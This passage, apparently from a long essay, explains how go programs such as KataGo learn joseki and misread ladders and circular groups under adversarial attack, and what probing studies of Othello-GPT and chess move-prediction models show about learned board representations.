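where V(c) is the average estimated result after the move, P(c) is the network's probability for it, n(c) is the number of visits the move has had and N is the total for all the moves. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network likes and the search hasn't examined much. On reaching a new position, the search adds it to the tree, and the network estimates the winner there. That estimate updates V for all the moves that led to it. After hundreds or thousands of visits, the program usually plays the move that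 received the most.

Training then moves the network's move probabilities towards the share of visits the search gave each move, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game. If the search finds a better corner move than the network first proposed, the network will give that move a higher probability next time.

In this process, a joseki appears when the search repeatedly selects the same sequence of moves for both sides. The sequence is not stored, and it can disappear if the evaluation of its final position changes. Each evaluation uses the whole board, so in principle a stone on D4 can change which move the program plays.

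### Why a joseki can still become a habit

The network learns from positions in proportion to how often they occur, so it can learn to play a frequent corner pattern out of habit. If a white stone stood on D4 in 90% of the training positions with the corner from Duan's joseki, the best prediction for a hypothetical network that ignored the lower left would be a probability of 0.9 for S17 and 0.1 for Q18. If the stone stood there in 99.9% of them, the best prediction would be 0.999 and 0.001.

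Training reduces a measure of error, which for the move probabilities is

−Σ π(m) log p(m),

where π(m) is the share of visits the search gave to move m and p(m) is the network's probability for it. If the search always finds the right move, ignoring D4 costs the network an average of 0.33 per position in the first case and only 0.008 in the second. So when exceptions are rare, training has about 40 times less to gain from teaching the network to look at D4.

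A program also needs more search to find rare exceptions. Suppose the lower left is empty, so that Q18 is right, and the search has so far estimated the two moves as equally good. By the formula above, a program whose network gives Q18 a probability of 0.1 would first try it after about 10 visits, and one whose network gives it 0.001 would take about 1,000. Even if the search had already estimated S17 as worse, with a V lower by 0.1, the second program would still need about 100. With only a few dozen visits, it would play the habitual move, S17.

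Wu took several steps in KataGo's training to make the search try unlikely moves. Like AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, KataGo mixes random noise into the probabilities for the next move, with a weight of one quarter. Wu noticed that the search could still drop a good move if it looked bad on its first visit. KataGo therefore gives any move visited at least once a minimum of √(2 × P × N) visits, where P is the move's probability and N is the total number of visits in the search. For a move with probability 0.05 in a search of 600 visits, the minimum is about 8. If the move still looks bad, KataGo removes these extra visits from the training data so that the network doesn't learn to imitate them.

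These measures help only in positions that the training games reach. If both sides always avoid a line, the network is not trained on the positions that follow it.

### The joseki of AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The human-trained AlphaGo usually played the joseki of its time, but it sometimes departed from them. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes its early invasions at the 3-3 point, the intersection three lines from each edge of a corner. Players had long considered the standard sequence unsuitable for the opening because it takes a small corner and gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out the last few exchanges, which made its corner slightly less secure but left the opponent's outside position weaker too, and it could finish the joseki later. In another joseki family, the Magic Sword, it often gave up its access to the outside for territory.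 Most players would have rejected that result because it gives the opponent a powerful wall, but AlphaGo's next move put the wall's value in doubt.

AlphaGo Zero is a better test of whether a program can find joseki without human examples, because it was trained without human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that the program rediscovered several common human joseki during training. It played some of them often for a while, but later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known.

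The rediscovered joseki are good evidence that at least some human corner play is sound for reasons a program can find on its own. AlphaGo Zero later dropped them, whereas the older programs' libraries changed only when a programmer edited them. But a preference for new joseki doesn't show that a program chooses between them according to the rest of the board, since it could have replaced one set of fixed sequences with a better one.

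AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, the clearest case in which the rest of the board matters. Silver and colleagues found that it understood them only much later in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

### Ladders as a test

Other developers soon rebuilt the design. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, lists Facebook's ELF OpenGo and the community project Leela Zero among the results. An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. But Facebook AI (2019) reported that the program never fully mastered ladders, and that AlphaZero hadn't either. The technical paper, *ELF OpenGo* (2019), came with a set of difficult ladder positions for testing. Leela Zero's users also often complained that it misread ladders.

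Strong go programs can misread ladders, which seems odd because beginners can follow one from one side of the board to the other, some 60 moves ahead, as Fotland points out. Beginners only have to repeat the same zigzag. A network has to judge the position in a fixed number of calculation steps, however long the ladder is. It can learn to check for stones along the diagonal, but Duan's examples show that this rule sometimes fails.

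Search can follow the ladder move by move, but only if it doesn't spend too many visits on other moves. Each visit adds one new position, so a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the visits needed. To reach the end of a 35-move ladder, the search needs about 400 visits if 90% of them stay on the ladder at every step, but about 12,000 if only 80% do. ELF OpenGo used 1,600 visits per move in its training games, so the search could fail to reach the end if the network assigned a modestly lower probability to each ladder move.

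A program can be superhuman overall and still misread ladders. ELF OpenGo used up to 80,000 search visits per move in its twenty wins against professionals, and few games are decided by a long ladder that one side has misjudged, so those wins were a weak test of ladder reading.

### KataGo's ladder inputs

In Wu's KataGo, ordinary program code reads out the ladders on the board before the network evaluates a position. The network then receives the results as four maps, along with the positions of the stones. Three maps mark the stones that an opponent could capture in a ladder, one each for the current turn, the previous turn and the turn before that. The fourth marks moves that would catch enemy stones in a ladder.

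KataGo's ladder maps resemble the ladder condition in GNU Go's taisha pattern, except that KataGo's code checks the whole board and nobody has to link it to a particular joseki. Wu tested a version without the ladder maps, the other go-specific inputs or two small endgame shortcuts. After about two days of training, its rating was 1168, against 1329 for the full program, and it would have needed roughly one and a half times as much training to catch up. The test removed all these aids together, so it doesn't show how much the ladder maps contributed.

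The maps also make it harder to find out what the network itself has learned, because in an ordinary ladder problem they put part of the answer in the input. Duan's joseki avoids this. When White has to choose between S17 and Q18, every group has at least three liberties, so there is no ladder to mark yet. The four maps are the same on both boards, and the network's input differs only in the white stone at D4. The relevant ladder first appears in the maps about a dozen moves later. Until then, either the network has to predict the ladder or the search has to reach it.

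KataGo's network can in principle connect a stone at D4 with a move at S17. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information spreads gradually across the board. In KataGo's first network, which had six blocks, it could spread 14 points, exactly the distance from D4 to S17. In the final 20-block network, it could cross the whole board. A shortcut called global pooling also computes averages and maximum values over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. Without it, the rating after two days was 1153 instead of 1329. Wu found this unsurprising, because go has tactics in which distant moves matter. But these averages alone aren't enough to tell whether a stone lies in the path of a ladder.

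### Training on varied games

A program is less likely to learn what a corner sequence depends on if its training games are all alike. Most reimplementations of AlphaZero for go used one board size and one set of rules, but KataGo varied both. Its main training run in 2019 produced about 4.2 million games, some on boards as small as 9 by 9. The komi and the rules on repetition and suicide varied between games, and a small share of games began from deliberately unusual openings. A single network learned to play all of these games.

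This variety matters for joseki because komi affects which corner results Black can accept, and a network that receives komi as an input and trains on different values can learn to take it into account. On a small board, the neighbouring corner is only a few points away, so the same first moves soon lead to different fights. However, Wu didn't compare the run with one on a fixed board and fixed rules, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Varied training games can also still leave out important positions, as KataGo's later losses involving circular groups showed.

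### Playing without search

With search turned off, a program plays the move its network gives the highest probability, so its habits should show most clearly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that, in this mode, the strongest KataGo network of the time was about 1,660 Elo points below ELF OpenGo at 80,000 visits, which puts it at the level of a weak professional. The estimate links results from different sets of opponents, so it could be off by a lot. Still, a network that plays anywhere near this level without reading ahead must handle many corners well in positions it has never seen. A small set of memorised sequences couldn't do that, because games leave known sequences early.

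A program's general strength is a poor guide to how well it plays ladders, and there don't seem to be any published ladder scores for 2025 or 2026 networks playing with little or no search. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still gives ELF OpenGo's ladders as an example of the flaws in programs of this type, and treats KataGo as a current leading program. KataGo's ladder maps presumably prevent many of the mistakes that ELF OpenGo makes in ladders that have already started.

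It is unclear how such a network handles ladders that are still a dozen moves away. A tester could collect pairs of positions like Duan's, in which a distant stone changes the right joseki, and run the same network on them with 1, 100 and 10,000 visits. If the network had learned how the distant stone affects the joseki, it would change its move at a single visit. If it changed its move only at 10,000 visits, the search would have produced the change, and the network's own first choice would still be the memorised move.

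## KataGo's failure on circular groups of stones

A circular group is a closed ring of connected stones around some enemy stones. Such groups hardly ever come up in self-play, so KataGo learns little about them. KataGo is far stronger than any human on average, but it loses these groups in ways an amateur would easily avoid.

### Counting liberties around a ring

The diagram shows a simplified ring in the middle of a larger board. X is Black, O is White, and KataGo plays White. Black's outer stones are safe, and it is White's turn.

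```
. . . X X X . . .
. X X X b X X X .
. X O O O O O X .
. X O X X a O X .
. X O X d X O X .
. X O X X X O X .
. X O O O O O X .
. X X X c X X X .
. . . X X X . . .
```

White's 16 stones surround seven black ones. The ring has three liberties, at a, b and c, and the black stones inside have two, at a and d. White should play a. Black can then fill only one of b and c before White plays d, which captures the seven stones and gives the ring plenty of room for two eyes. If White plays elsewhere first, Black fills b and the ring is lost, because if White then plays a, Black plays c and captures everything. The two outcomes differ by about 50 points.

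The rings in KataGo's real losses are bigger and less tidy, but the defence is much the same. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur can almost always defend by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo plays elsewhere instead. In the lost games that *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* examines, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the opponent captured the ring.

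### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" reports that the weakness was found by training a second program, called an adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned much as KataGo did, with two changes. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo and not imitate it, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its network started with random weights and trained against increasingly strong versions of KataGo.

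The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass and end the game while behind. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about passing and trained another adversary, which learned to attack using circular groups. Training this second adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human level. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays go badly and loses to amateurs.

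Kellin Pelrine, a go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine handicap stones. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Since a person could apply the same strategy in new games, KataGo's weakness wasn't limited to one fixed sequence of moves.

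Other go programs have the weakness too. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 3.5% is only about 575 points below the opponent. ELF OpenGo beats top professionals, so a program that loses to amateurs shouldn't come that close to it. Other people have since used rings by hand against both programs, and against Sai and FineArt.

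### A rule that fails when the group closes

Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network judges ordinary groups well but misjudges these because it learned a local method for deciding whether a group is alive, and that method doesn't carry over to large rings. Such a method might check, from each stone, whether there is an eye in each direction along the group. In most groups, two directions lead to different places, so finding an eye both ways means the group has two eyes and is safe. On a ring, both directions can lead to the same eye, which the method would count twice. Nobody has shown that KataGo's network does exactly this, but it would explain why the program is so confident.

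*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compares KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differ by a single stone, which closes the ring in one of them. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. Later training on rings changed the activity in the same places. The comparison covers only one pair of positions, but it suggests that the network handles a closed ring differently from a nearly identical open group.

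Ordinary training does little to correct such a method. Suppose a ring decided one game in 10,000, and KataGo lost all of those games. Against an equal opponent, it would otherwise have won half of them, so its win rate would fall by 0.005 percentage points. That is less than a tenth of an Elo point, which is too small for a normal strength test to detect.

### Hand-made rings

Wu was already supplying KataGo with unusual positions that self-play neglects, and about 14% of its training games start from them. According to Tseng and colleagues, this improves its play in Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long and complicated joseki. Tony Wang, one of the researchers who trained the adversaries, lists the Flying Dagger and ladders as weaknesses that go programs used to share. Because of targeted countermeasures, players can no longer use either to beat top programs consistently.

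In December 2022, Wu began starting some of KataGo's training games from hand-made positions with rings, based on the adversary's play. These games were 0.08% of the total at first, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as go players online found other kinds of ring. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 119 of 2,050 games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 when KataGo had 32 visits.

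But after more training against KataGo's newer networks, the adversary won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues then trained it further against later networks, and it won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network. Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the same adversary's win rate had dropped to 3%. Another round of training produced an adversary that beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

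The new adversary's ring was oblong and larger than the original. The adversary's training, including what it inherited from earlier adversaries, used 9% as much computing as that of the network it beat. The last round accounted for less than a tenth of the adversary's total.

The flying dagger and the ring may have responded so differently because a joseki has a limited number of sensible variations, and they all begin in the same corner. A ring can be almost any size, almost anywhere on the board, with many different groups inside it, so a few examples cover much less of what can happen.

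Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings that is closer to the joseki player's mistake. KataGo gives away two stones in a common local shape where the player normally captures one stone back. In these games, the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it did much worse when KataGo searched more.

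The network's input marks moves that superko forbids, so the network had this information. But Wu found that its raw predictions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. The same shape occurs fairly often in normal games, where it is harmless and the rule hardly ever matters. KataGo had learned what usually happens in the shape, but not the condition that the outcome depends on.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

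A few tenths of a percent may have been too little practice, so Tseng and colleagues trained the original 2022 network against adversaries on a much larger scale. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once KataGo had learned to win, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary until it could beat KataGo again or the round's computing budget ran out.

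At 256 visits, KataGo soon beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But it remained vulnerable to the next one. The ninth adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All nine adversaries used rings, but the details changed. The second put a very large group inside the ring. In rounds four to six the inner group was small, and the adversary placed it at the edge of its own territory and waited for KataGo to come in and cut it off. The seventh and eighth built the inner group around kos, shapes in which the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth ended up with a small diamond of stones. A person who knows how to beat one of these adversaries almost certainly knows how to beat them all, and so would hardly notice a change in difficulty.

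The researchers also trained two adversaries that hadn't taken part in the nine rounds. Both again learned to capture rings, and at 512 visits they beat the final KataGo in 81% and 91% of games. One of them used bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. These connections are normally strong because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the player can connect at the other. The adversary let KataGo build a ring held together by bamboo joints and then threatened to cut one. KataGo connected, as a player normally would, but this removed a liberty that the ring needed, and the adversary captured the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left in atari.

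At 4,096 visits, though, these two adversaries won only 4% and 5% of their games. So nine rounds had made KataGo harder to beat, at least for programs that started without the experience of the earlier rounds. The extra training also made it weaker in ordinary play, by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

The programs that share this weakness mostly use convolutional networks, which spread information gradually from point to point. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a 2023 post about the original attack, suspected that this was the cause. If so, training on particular rings would only move the weakness elsewhere, "like squeezing a balloon".

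Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board in a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play. It reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer even misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where distance should be much less of a problem.

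The table shows the win rates of the strongest adversary against each network, with a dash where there is no published figure.

| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no training on rings | 97% | – |
| May 2023, hand-made rings | 47% | – |
| December 2023, more hand-made rings | 65% | 35% |
| May 2024, rings from later adversaries added | 75% | 56% |
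| After nine rounds against adversaries | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer, no training on rings | – | 78% |

The rows don't reliably rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. For example, the 47% for May 2023 doesn't mean that KataGo got worse afterwards.

The transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as its ordinary play improved, and so did a small convolutional network trained for comparison. This suggests that self-play probably causes the weakness. A program that only plays against itself faces an opponent that misjudges rings in the same way, so neither side gains much by building or attacking one. Tseng and colleagues think this is likely, but they didn't train a program by a different method to check.

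Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* names rings and ladders as the two long-range patterns that AlphaZero's design handles badly, and proposes a network with both kinds of layer. This network raised accuracy at recognising ladders in human games from 59% to 80%. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a plain convolutional network on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

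KataGo has since added experimental support for training transformers, listed in the May 2026 release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, and finished networks followed that summer. In *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the analysis service AI Sensei reports that they play significantly better and misread complicated fights less often. There doesn't seem to be a published test of these networks on rings. The 2024 experiment gives reason to doubt that the new design fixes the problem by itself, although it used a much weaker program that had no special training on rings. Good results against the old adversaries wouldn't show that the weakness is gone either, since KataGo has repeatedly learned to beat old adversaries and then lost to new ones.

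### Examples or the idea of a ring

KataGo may have memorised the rings it trained on without learning what they had in common. The best evidence for this is the nine rounds, in which KataGo trained extensively and retained what it had learned about the old shapes, but still failed on new ones that look equally easy to a person.

But KataGo can't have learned only individual positions. The adversaries don't replay the same game, so a network that beats one of them nearly every time must handle many positions that are new to it. KataGo also seems to have learned faster from positions added later. After Wu added the first hand-made rings, the original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall dramatically. When he added positions from a later adversary, the fall came sooner. That adversary nearly always built the same shape inside its ring, perhaps because most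 other shapes had stopped working.

KataGo probably learned something broader than the examples but narrower than an amateur's method. An amateur counts the liberties of the ring and of the stones inside it, which works for any shape. KataGo's network seems to have learned to evaluate certain families of rings correctly while evaluating the rest as before.

More search helps, as it should if the network misjudges the position but the program can still read out the capture. Increasing the search from 4,096 visits to 65,536 cut the ninth adversary's win rate from 59% to 42%, a small gain for 16 times as much search. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo needs more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself. A confident mistake by the network can keep the search from reaching the move that saves the ring.

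In October 2025, KataGo gained an optional feature that works around this for people who study games with it. If the user steps forward through a variation until KataGo finds a move it had overlooked, the program can use what it found when the user steps back, but the user still has to know which variation to explore.

The contest is also arguably unfair, because nobody can hold a human professional's play fixed and train a program against it for the equivalent of several years on a graphics processor. Such a program would probably find blind spots in the professional too. The adversaries' win rates therefore don't show how often KataGo fails in ordinary games, or whether humans have fewer weaknesses overall. They do show that KataGo misjudges a whole class of positions that amateurs judge correctly, and that it still did so after training on thousands of examples.

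### Superhuman on average

A 2023 forum post stated its conclusion in its title, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Whether that is true depends on whether "superhuman" describes average results or the worst case. Tseng and colleagues estimated the original 2022 network's rating at about 5,120 Elo points with 4,096 visits, while the highest human rating on the same scale was 3,877. By the Elo formula, that human would win about one game in 1,300. The estimate extends the scale far beyond any human results, but the gap is clearly large.

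Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. This does not hold for the original adversary, which beats KataGo but loses to amateurs who themselves lose to KataGo. A single rating for each player therefore cannot describe all three results.

A match in July 2026 gives a more direct measure of KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap in three games against it. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he lost the first badly and won the second by 4.5 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points. The two newspapers put his head start at about 17 and 18.5 points, slightly less than the 21 that two stones are worth in theory. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns, so it was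 not at its strongest.

Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to win two games out of three, whereas Pelrine had beaten an earlier KataGo after giving it nine. Shin doesn't appear to have used circular groups. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger, the joseki that go programs used to misplay, but according to 羊城晚报 he chose it because such a long joseki settles a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

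## Othello and chess models trained only on lists of moves

Some researchers have trained networks only on lists of moves. The networks learn to predict the next move, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Unlike KataGo, they aren't given the board position, and no program code identifies the legal moves for them. Because the researchers choose every training game, they can remove an opening completely and test whether the network can still handle it.

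These experiments mostly measure how often a network's moves are legal, not how strong they are. But a network can't reliably play legal moves unless it tracks how earlier moves changed the board. One that had only memorised familiar sequences would start making illegal moves soon after a game became unfamiliar.

### An opening removed from training

Two players play Othello on an 8 by 8 board, starting with four discs in the middle. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The line can run in any direction, and one move can trap discs in several lines. A player with no such move misses a turn. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

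```
    1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
  A . . . . . . . .
  B . . . . . . . .
  C . . . . * . . .
  D . . . X O * . .
  E . . * O X . . .
  F . . . * . . . .
  G . . . . . . . .
  H . . . . . . . .
```

X is Black, O is White, and the stars mark Black's four possible first moves. If Black plays C5, the white disc at D5 turns black because it lies between C5 and E5.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has the same design as the GPT language models, but its vocabulary is 60 squares instead of words. Its input did not indicate that C5 is next to D5 or that discs change colour.

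In games it hadn't seen, the move the network ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't have done this by memorising whole games. Even if players had only five legal moves at each turn, there would be about 30 billion ways to play the first 15 moves, so most test games soon differ from all 20 million training games. But the network could have memorised the first few moves.

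To test whether the network relied on stored openings, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which began with C5. Its error rate on test games was 0.02%. Even if only a quarter of the test games began with C5 and those games contained every mistake, their error rate would be no more than about 0.1%. The network had no stored C5 openings to recall, so memorisation of openings can't explain the result.

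The missing games were still fairly similar to the others. The four first moves are mirror images or rotations of one another, so every game that begins with C5 has an exact counterpart that begins with E3. This symmetry alone doesn't help a network that receives C5 and E3 as unrelated words. A more serious limit of the test is that different move orders can lead to the same board. If Black plays C5, White C6 and Black D6, the board is the same as if Black had played D6 first and C5 third. The training games included the second order, so they included this board.

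Li and colleagues point this out. They wanted to prevent the network from memorising its input, which consists only of moves, not boards. Their experiment therefore shows that the network can handle new sequences, but is weaker evidence that it can handle new kinds of position. A go player who passed a similar test would recognise a familiar corner after an unusual move order, but might still misjudge it when a distant stone changed.

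### Reading the board from the network

A model could recognise that two move orders lead to the same position by working out the board. After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 numbers for that point in the game. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers whether each square was black, white or empty.

The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, computes only weighted sums of the 512 numbers, and it was wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer. A probe with one extra layer of its own was wrong on only 1.7% at best. This second kind of probe was wrong on over 25% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so it couldn't have worked out the board by itself.

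A linear probe is much more accurate when it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the probe's labels from black, white and empty to mine, theirs and empty, and it was over 99% accurate from about the middle of the network onwards. A disc that stays black counts as mine on Black's turns and as theirs on White's. If the network records discs this way, its numbers for a black disc change every turn, so a single weighted sum can't match them to "black".

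These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because a list of moves already reveals much of the board. It shows which squares have discs and who placed each one, and many discs never change colour. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on this information alone, without calculating which discs had flipped, and they were right on about 80% of squares. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flipped discs. The linear probe for mine and theirs reached 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the simple classifiers and a perfect score, so the network does seem to track them.

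In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy, so the finding isn't specific to Othello-GPT.

### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal representation of the board and watched its predictions. Changing one disc can greatly alter which moves are legal. For example, if D5 were black instead of white in the diagram above, Black could no longer play C5 or D6, but could play F3.

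The researchers kept the list of moves the same and adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe's output changed the colour of one disc. They edited several layers in turn because each later layer also draws on unedited information from earlier moves. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Across 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors. Without the edit, the average would have been 2.68.

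In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board. The average for these was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. These impossible boards are the best evidence in the study against recall, since no training game could have contained them. Although each edit changed only one disc, the edits show that the network uses its internal board to choose legal moves, but not that it always computes that board correctly from the moves.

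### A collection of local rules

A network could have an accurate internal board by using many narrow rules, each for a few squares, without having learned a general rule for flipping discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which Lin and others had found the year before. When a player has just played A4, and both B4 and C4 contain discs, one of OthelloGPT's units marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's.

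Like a joseki learned by rote, this rule is often right but can fail. It doesn't take into account the colours of the discs. A4 might be legal because of a different line, in which case B4 and C4 may not change, and other parts of the network have to correct the mistake.

Local rules can sometimes be an adequate substitute for understanding, however. In Othello, an empty square is a legal move if any line leading away from it starts with one or more enemy discs followed by one of the player's own. Counting every direction and length, there are only 960 such patterns for the 60 squares where players can move. A network that had learned all 960 and always tracked the board correctly would never make an illegal move. No similar list could cover joseki, because the right choice of joseki can depend on stones almost anywhere on the board.

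Singh and colleagues looked for rules like these automatically. For each unit, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the unit would be. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in a unit's activity for 913 of 2,048 units.

Singh and colleagues then switched off the units that responded to a particular pattern making a square legal. For squares outside the crowded centre, the network's probability for the square fell by more than 90% in 34% of the positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of the positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The units therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in most positions the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also contribute. The researchers note that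 their method misses the mechanisms that carry changes of colour from one move to the next.

If Othello-GPT works out the board from many imperfect rules, it should make more mistakes later in the game, when there are more discs and many have changed colour several times. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching an average of 7.1% by move 58. The 0.01% error rate is far lower because it counts only the network's first choice. A program that picked moves at random according to the network's probabilities would therefore break the rules much more often than one that always played the most probable move.

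Probes trained on labelled examples of the network's internal activity accurately separated legal from illegal moves. They could also distinguish between moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs and moves that only the opponent could play. A simpler method used no labels and measured only how far the activity shifted from one move to the next. It scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a second network to split the activity into simpler parts raised this to about 75%.

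### Two games in one network

In ordinary Othello, each list of moves leads to only one board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on a mixture of two games, where this is not always true. In one variant, a move that traps a long line flips only the two discs at its ends. The games are identical until someone traps at least three discs in a line. After that, the same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

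A network trained on 20 million games of each kind predicted moves in both almost as well as possible. It didn't keep a separate system for each game. When the researchers edited its representation of the board in one game using a probe trained on the other, the edit worked nearly as well as with the right probe. A small part of the fourth and fifth layers determined which game's rules the network applied. By adjusting that part, the researchers could move the network towards either game before any move had shown which one was being played.

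Switching this part off had little effect on average. The network still gave 96.4% of its probability to legal moves, compared with 99.9% before. But the probability it gave to moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. An ordinary test would barely show this rise, because it matters in few positions which game is being played.

The result was different with a variant that had much less in common with Othello. Its players can move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear. Of 20 million random games of this variant, about 19,500 would still be possible Othello games at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and probably none after move 12. On longer move lists that fitted both games, probes read the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only about 67%, although they read the variant's board well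 in typical games of the variant.

So the network could track the variant's board, but didn't where doing so would barely have helped it predict moves in the training games. Adjusting its second layer towards the variant raised the accuracy to 77%. Not tracking the variant's board didn't harm the network's predictions, because a long list of moves that fits both games almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games, so they didn't measure how rare a set of rules must be before a network fails to track its board.

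### Leaving the lines that experts play

Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games. Its training was closer to studying openings, because the moves came from strong players. Its error rate on unseen championship games was 5.17%.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, had both versions generate whole games, all of which were legal. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal move, the version trained on championship games completed only 66% of games legally. At 10%, it completed 5%. The version trained on random games stayed at 97% or above in both cases.

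The 66% overstates how well the championship version handled unexpected moves. In a game of 60 moves, a 1% chance of replacement per move leaves about 55% of games with no replacement. Only about a quarter of the remaining games stayed legal to the end, so one unexpected move was usually enough to make the championship version break the rules.

They also tested pairs of openings that lead to the same board, like the two orders of C5 and D6 above. For each pair, they generated 30 continuations that the network rated plausible after the first opening. The network passed if it also rated all of them plausible after the second. The random-game version passed 98% of the time, and the championship version almost never did. This test is somewhat unfair to the championship version, because players who prefer different move orders may also choose different moves later, so even a perfect predictor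 of human play could fail. The test with replaced moves is better evidence because it checks only whether the network's moves are legal.

The version trained on random games had almost 180 times as many games to learn from as the version trained on expert games. This comparison is therefore not enough to conclude that copying experts produces rote play while random games teach the rules, because the difference could also come from the number of games.

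### Opponents that look for illegal replies

Random replacements will find common weaknesses but may miss rare ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used opponents that choose legal chess moves to make a network reply illegally, in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 models on six sets of games. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The others contained 500,000 high-quality human games, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

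Four models were trained on each set. One learned to predict the next move in the game. Another learned to spread its probability over all the legal moves, which teaches the rules more directly. The other two had the same goals but also learned to report the state of the board.

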